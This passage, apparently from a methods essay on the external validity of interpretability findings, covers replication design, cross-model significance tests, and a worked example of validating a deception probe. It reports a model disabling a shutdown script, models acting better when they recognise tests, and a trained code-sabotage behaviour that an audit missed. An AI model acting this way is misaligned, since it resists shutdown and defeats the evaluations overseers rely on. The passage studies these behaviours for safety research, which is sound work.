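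The project's two pages are inconsistent about other model families. The page on E6 describes the circuit as "partially validated across models". Xu's results suggest a mixed answer, since the heads that attend to the repeated name mattered in Pythia and OLMo but hardly affected OLMoE's accuracy.

The checklist rates induction heads as the most robust finding in the field, which is justified as a claim that such heads exist in many model families. However, the matching rule behind the rating scores where the heads attend, not the effect of disabling them. In Xu's indirect-object task, disabling induction heads changed accuracy by at most three points in any model.

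The checklist was designed for interventions, so its first three criteria do not apply to a probe that only reads activations. It also has no criterion for real traffic, alarm thresholds or users who try to evade a monitor, so a circuit could meet all six criteria without supporting any claim about deployment.

### What replications can show

A claim about several models usually rests on several studies with somewhat different designs. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, show why this is a problem. The difference between two results has three parts:

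result 1 − result 2 = difference between settings + difference between designs + chance

Two studies of different models may get different results because the mechanism works differently in the two models, which is a failure of external validity. The results may also differ because the studies make different comparisons or measure the outcome differently. With only two results, nobody can tell how much each of these contributes to the difference.

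Seth and colleagues' data provide an example. Their indirect-object circuits scored as follows:

| | Replacing outside activations | Setting them to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.24 |

Suppose one team had tested only Phi-2, by replacement, and another only Gemma, by zeroing. Their results would differ by 0.74, and readers might conclude that the circuit fails to generalise. The models differ by only 0.02 when both are tested by replacement, which would mean nearly all of the gap comes from the change of test, but they differ by 0.76 when both are tested by zeroing, which would mean nearly all of it comes from the models. Both teams would have to run both tests to discover this.

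Slough and Tyson call studies harmonised if they make the same comparison and measure it in the same way. They prove that whether studies agree is informative about external validity only if they are harmonised. The designs need not be identical, as long as they play the same role in each setting. For steering, researchers could refit the vector on each model, set its strength to a fixed multiple of that model's average activation length, and use the same prompts and raters throughout.

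Adding more studies reduces the influence of chance but does not solve the problem, because each study with a different design adds another way for the signs to disagree, or to agree for the wrong reason. Ten loosely matched replications can therefore be harder to interpret than two closely matched ones.

This is a somewhat pessimistic reading of the mathematics. The proof shows that changing the design can flip the sign of an effect, but not that this happens often. If an effect is large under every design anyone has tried, the variety of designs is reassuring. Variety is less helpful when effects are small or results conflict, and then the best next step is to change one part of the design at a time.

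Slough and Tyson also warn against the common shortcut of comparing a significant result in one study with a non-significant result in another. Finding a significant effect in Llama but not in Qwen is weak evidence that the models differ, because the two effects may be almost the same size.

### Testing for an effect in the same direction

Researchers who have harmonised their studies can test whether an effect points the same way in several models. Suppose they refit a refusal vector on each of five models and test whether it raises that model's refusal rate. The one-sided p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. Counting the four below 0.05 is too generous, because with five independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 23%.

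Egami and Hartman, in *Elements of External Validity*, propose a correction. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest and call them p(1), p(2) and so on. Then, for each r, compute

adjusted p(r) = the larger of (K − r + 1) × p(r) and adjusted p(r − 1)

For r = 1, the adjusted value is K × p(1). Each adjusted value tests the hypothesis that fewer than r of the models have a positive effect.

| Positive effect in at least | p(r) | Multiplier | Adjusted p |
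|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 2 models | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 3 models | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 4 models | 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 models | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

At the 0.05 level, the data support an effect in at least three of the five models. The calculation matches the Holm correction, a standard adjustment for running several tests, so the researchers can also identify which three. The fifth model's p-value of 0.20 does not show that it lacks the effect, because the test may have been too small to detect it.

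The correction is valid even if the p-values depend on one another, as they may when researchers use the same prompts for every model. The appendix to *Elements of External Validity* describes a more powerful version that researchers can use if each model gets its own independent sample. It uses Fisher's method to combine p(r) with all the larger p-values. For r = 4, this gives a p-value of about 0.037, which supports an effect in at least four models. Researchers should choose the version before they see the results.

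Neither version covers a sixth model. To generalize to one, Egami and Hartman must also assume that the effect in the target lies between the smallest and largest of the effects studied. Even then, all of the studied effects must be positive, because otherwise the range includes zero. Here the test that all five are positive gives an adjusted p of 0.20, so the inference fails. Nobody drew the five models at random from a population of models, so "three of five" is also not an estimate that the vector works in 60% of models.

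Researchers can make the range assumption more plausible by including models where they expect an unusually weak or strong effect. This is hard when they cannot predict the effect, as with the previous-token heads that helped one of Xu's three models and hindered the other two.

The choice of population can also change whether the evidence supports a claim. Egami and Hartman reanalysed a field experiment in Miami in which canvassers talked to voters about prejudice against transgender people. The estimated effect on support for an anti-discrimination law was positive in three measurements, one taken straight after voters had seen an attack advertisement, and the test supported a positive effect in all three. When they reweighted the sample to represent all registered voters in the county, the estimates stayed positive, but the test no longer supported an effect in even one measurement.

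### Practical success and causal reasons

Interpretability researchers disagree about what could justify a claim about an untested model or situation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) argues for judging methods by their success on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a larger goal, such as catching a model that hides its intentions.

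Their argument draws on their experience at Google DeepMind, where they spent much of 2024 improving SAEs. They mostly judged SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, and found it hard to tell what better scores meant. They learned far more by testing whether SAE probes generalised better than ordinary probes, and the SAE probes mostly did not. They also cite an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests was 0%, partly because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

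Joshi and colleagues reply that researchers need a reason to expect success on a proxy to generalise. Several internal explanations may account for the same success, and under some of them the method would fail on the real goal. A lie detector might succeed because it tracks lying, or because it tracks the role-play format of the test. In their view, researchers need evidence or assumptions that rule out the explanations under which the method would fail. They cite the failure of SAE probes on shifted data as an example of what happens without such support.

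Both sides appeal to the same result about SAE probes. Nanda and colleagues take it to show that practical tests expose weak methods, whereas Joshi and colleagues take it to show that the training data did not determine which features should generalise. But the theory from Joshi and colleagues does not explain the whole result, because ordinary probes have no such guarantee either, and they usually did better than SAE probes on the shifted data.

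Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to test on a different distribution and to be wary of results from tiny models and model organisms. They also use causal tests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, they suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

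*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic response to Nanda and colleagues, points out that their approach includes no account of how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking its goal.

If researchers can sample the target setting, they can test whether a finding holds there, and they need no theory to report that a monitor worked on last month's traffic. A causal argument is most needed when they can't sample the target, as with a future model that conceals its goals, but its assumptions may be just as hard to check. Causal reasoning is probably most useful for choosing the next proxy task. For example, if a truth probe might be tracking compliance with instructions, researchers can write questions on which truth and compliance conflict, as von Klinski and colleagues did.

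### Interpretability in developers' safety documents

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is an example of how a developer states what such evidence supports. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers it "likely, though not certain" that they would have caught misaligned goals that were active in a broad variety of contexts. It does not think they would likely have caught goals that were inactive in the contexts they studied.

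This statement is careful because it specifies the model and the kind of problem the method would probably miss. But "likely" is a judgement here, not a measured detection rate. The closest measurements come from audits of deliberately misaligned models. Those audits relied heavily on behavioural tests and used older or weaker models. Anthropic had worked extensively to make the planted trait hard to find in only one of the major exercises, and it had not fully repeated the exercises with its newest tools or on its most capable models.

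Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview uses steering to address the worry that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Researchers suppressed the model's representations of evaluation awareness and repeated the behavioural audits. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful system prompts and misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

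Anthropic treats the steering results as "some evidence" against misbehaviour that appears only when the model thinks a situation is real, but admits it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal such misbehaviour. Earlier research supports the technique in general, but nobody had shown that it applies to Anthropic's own settings, and Anthropic did not use it in its most realistic audits.

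The overall conclusion depends on the steering evidence more than these caveats suggest, because steering matters most where the other evidence is weakest. Anthropic concludes that steering and monitored internal use together make it unlikely that evaluation awareness has undermined its assessment. It relies mainly on internal use, which provides little evidence about extreme or adversarial situations. For those situations, it relies on audits, supported by steering.

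The same update reports that an audit failed to detect a behaviour Anthropic had trained into a model. The model put flaws into code, but only after it had used the same external memory file across several sessions. Anthropic argues that similar behaviour in Mythos Preview would not cause harm, because the model's current internal use would not trigger it. A new tool or a new way of running the model could trigger it, so either should prompt another audit.

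Ratings in such documents can also go out of date quickly. In February, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions "very low but not negligible". Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that by August Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

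### From a deception probe to a defensible claim

Suppose a company trains a probe on Model A, which runs its customer-service assistant. The probe is trained on honest replies and on lies that the system prompt instructed the model to tell. On new examples of the same kind, the probe has an AUROC of 0.98, and someone drafts the claim "Our probe detects deception".

The team first checks whether something simpler could explain the probe's score. A classifier that reads only the text of the conversation scores 0.85, and the best probe on 20 copies of the model with random weights scores 0.74. The team's probe scores higher than both, so the team can write, "In Model A, the probe separates instructed lies from honest replies better than a text classifier."

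Next, the team tests three kinds of lies that were not in the training data. The probe scores 0.91 on concealed mistakes, 0.83 on invented company policies and 0.57 on false agreement with the customer. The team can no longer claim that the probe detects "deception", because it is close to guessing on one common kind. Adding examples of false agreement to the training data raises that score to 0.90, but the new score no longer measures performance on an unseen kind of lie. The original 0.57 is still the better guide to how the probe might do on a kind of lie nobody has thought of.

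The team then fixes the retrained probe's alarm threshold and runs the probe on real conversations, where it flags 1.2% of honest replies. Reviewers who cannot see the probe's scores go through customer complaints and confirm 60 lies. The probe had flagged 39 of them, a detection rate of 65% (95% confidence interval roughly 52% to 76%). This rate covers only lies that customers noticed, and the probe may do worse on subtler ones.

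If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, about one alarm in 20 is real. When the probe stays silent, the chance that a reply is a lie falls only from 0.1% to about 0.035%. The alarms could help the company choose replies for human review, but their absence is not good evidence that the assistant is honest. The team settles on this wording:

"In Model A, version 3.1, the probe flagged 39 of 60 lies that reviewers confirmed from customer complaints in October, and 1.2% of honest replies. We use it to select replies for review. It may miss kinds of lies that were not in its training data. We have not tested it on lies that customers did not notice, against users who try to evade it, or on other models. We will repeat the tests after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools."

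An auditor can check every part of this statement.
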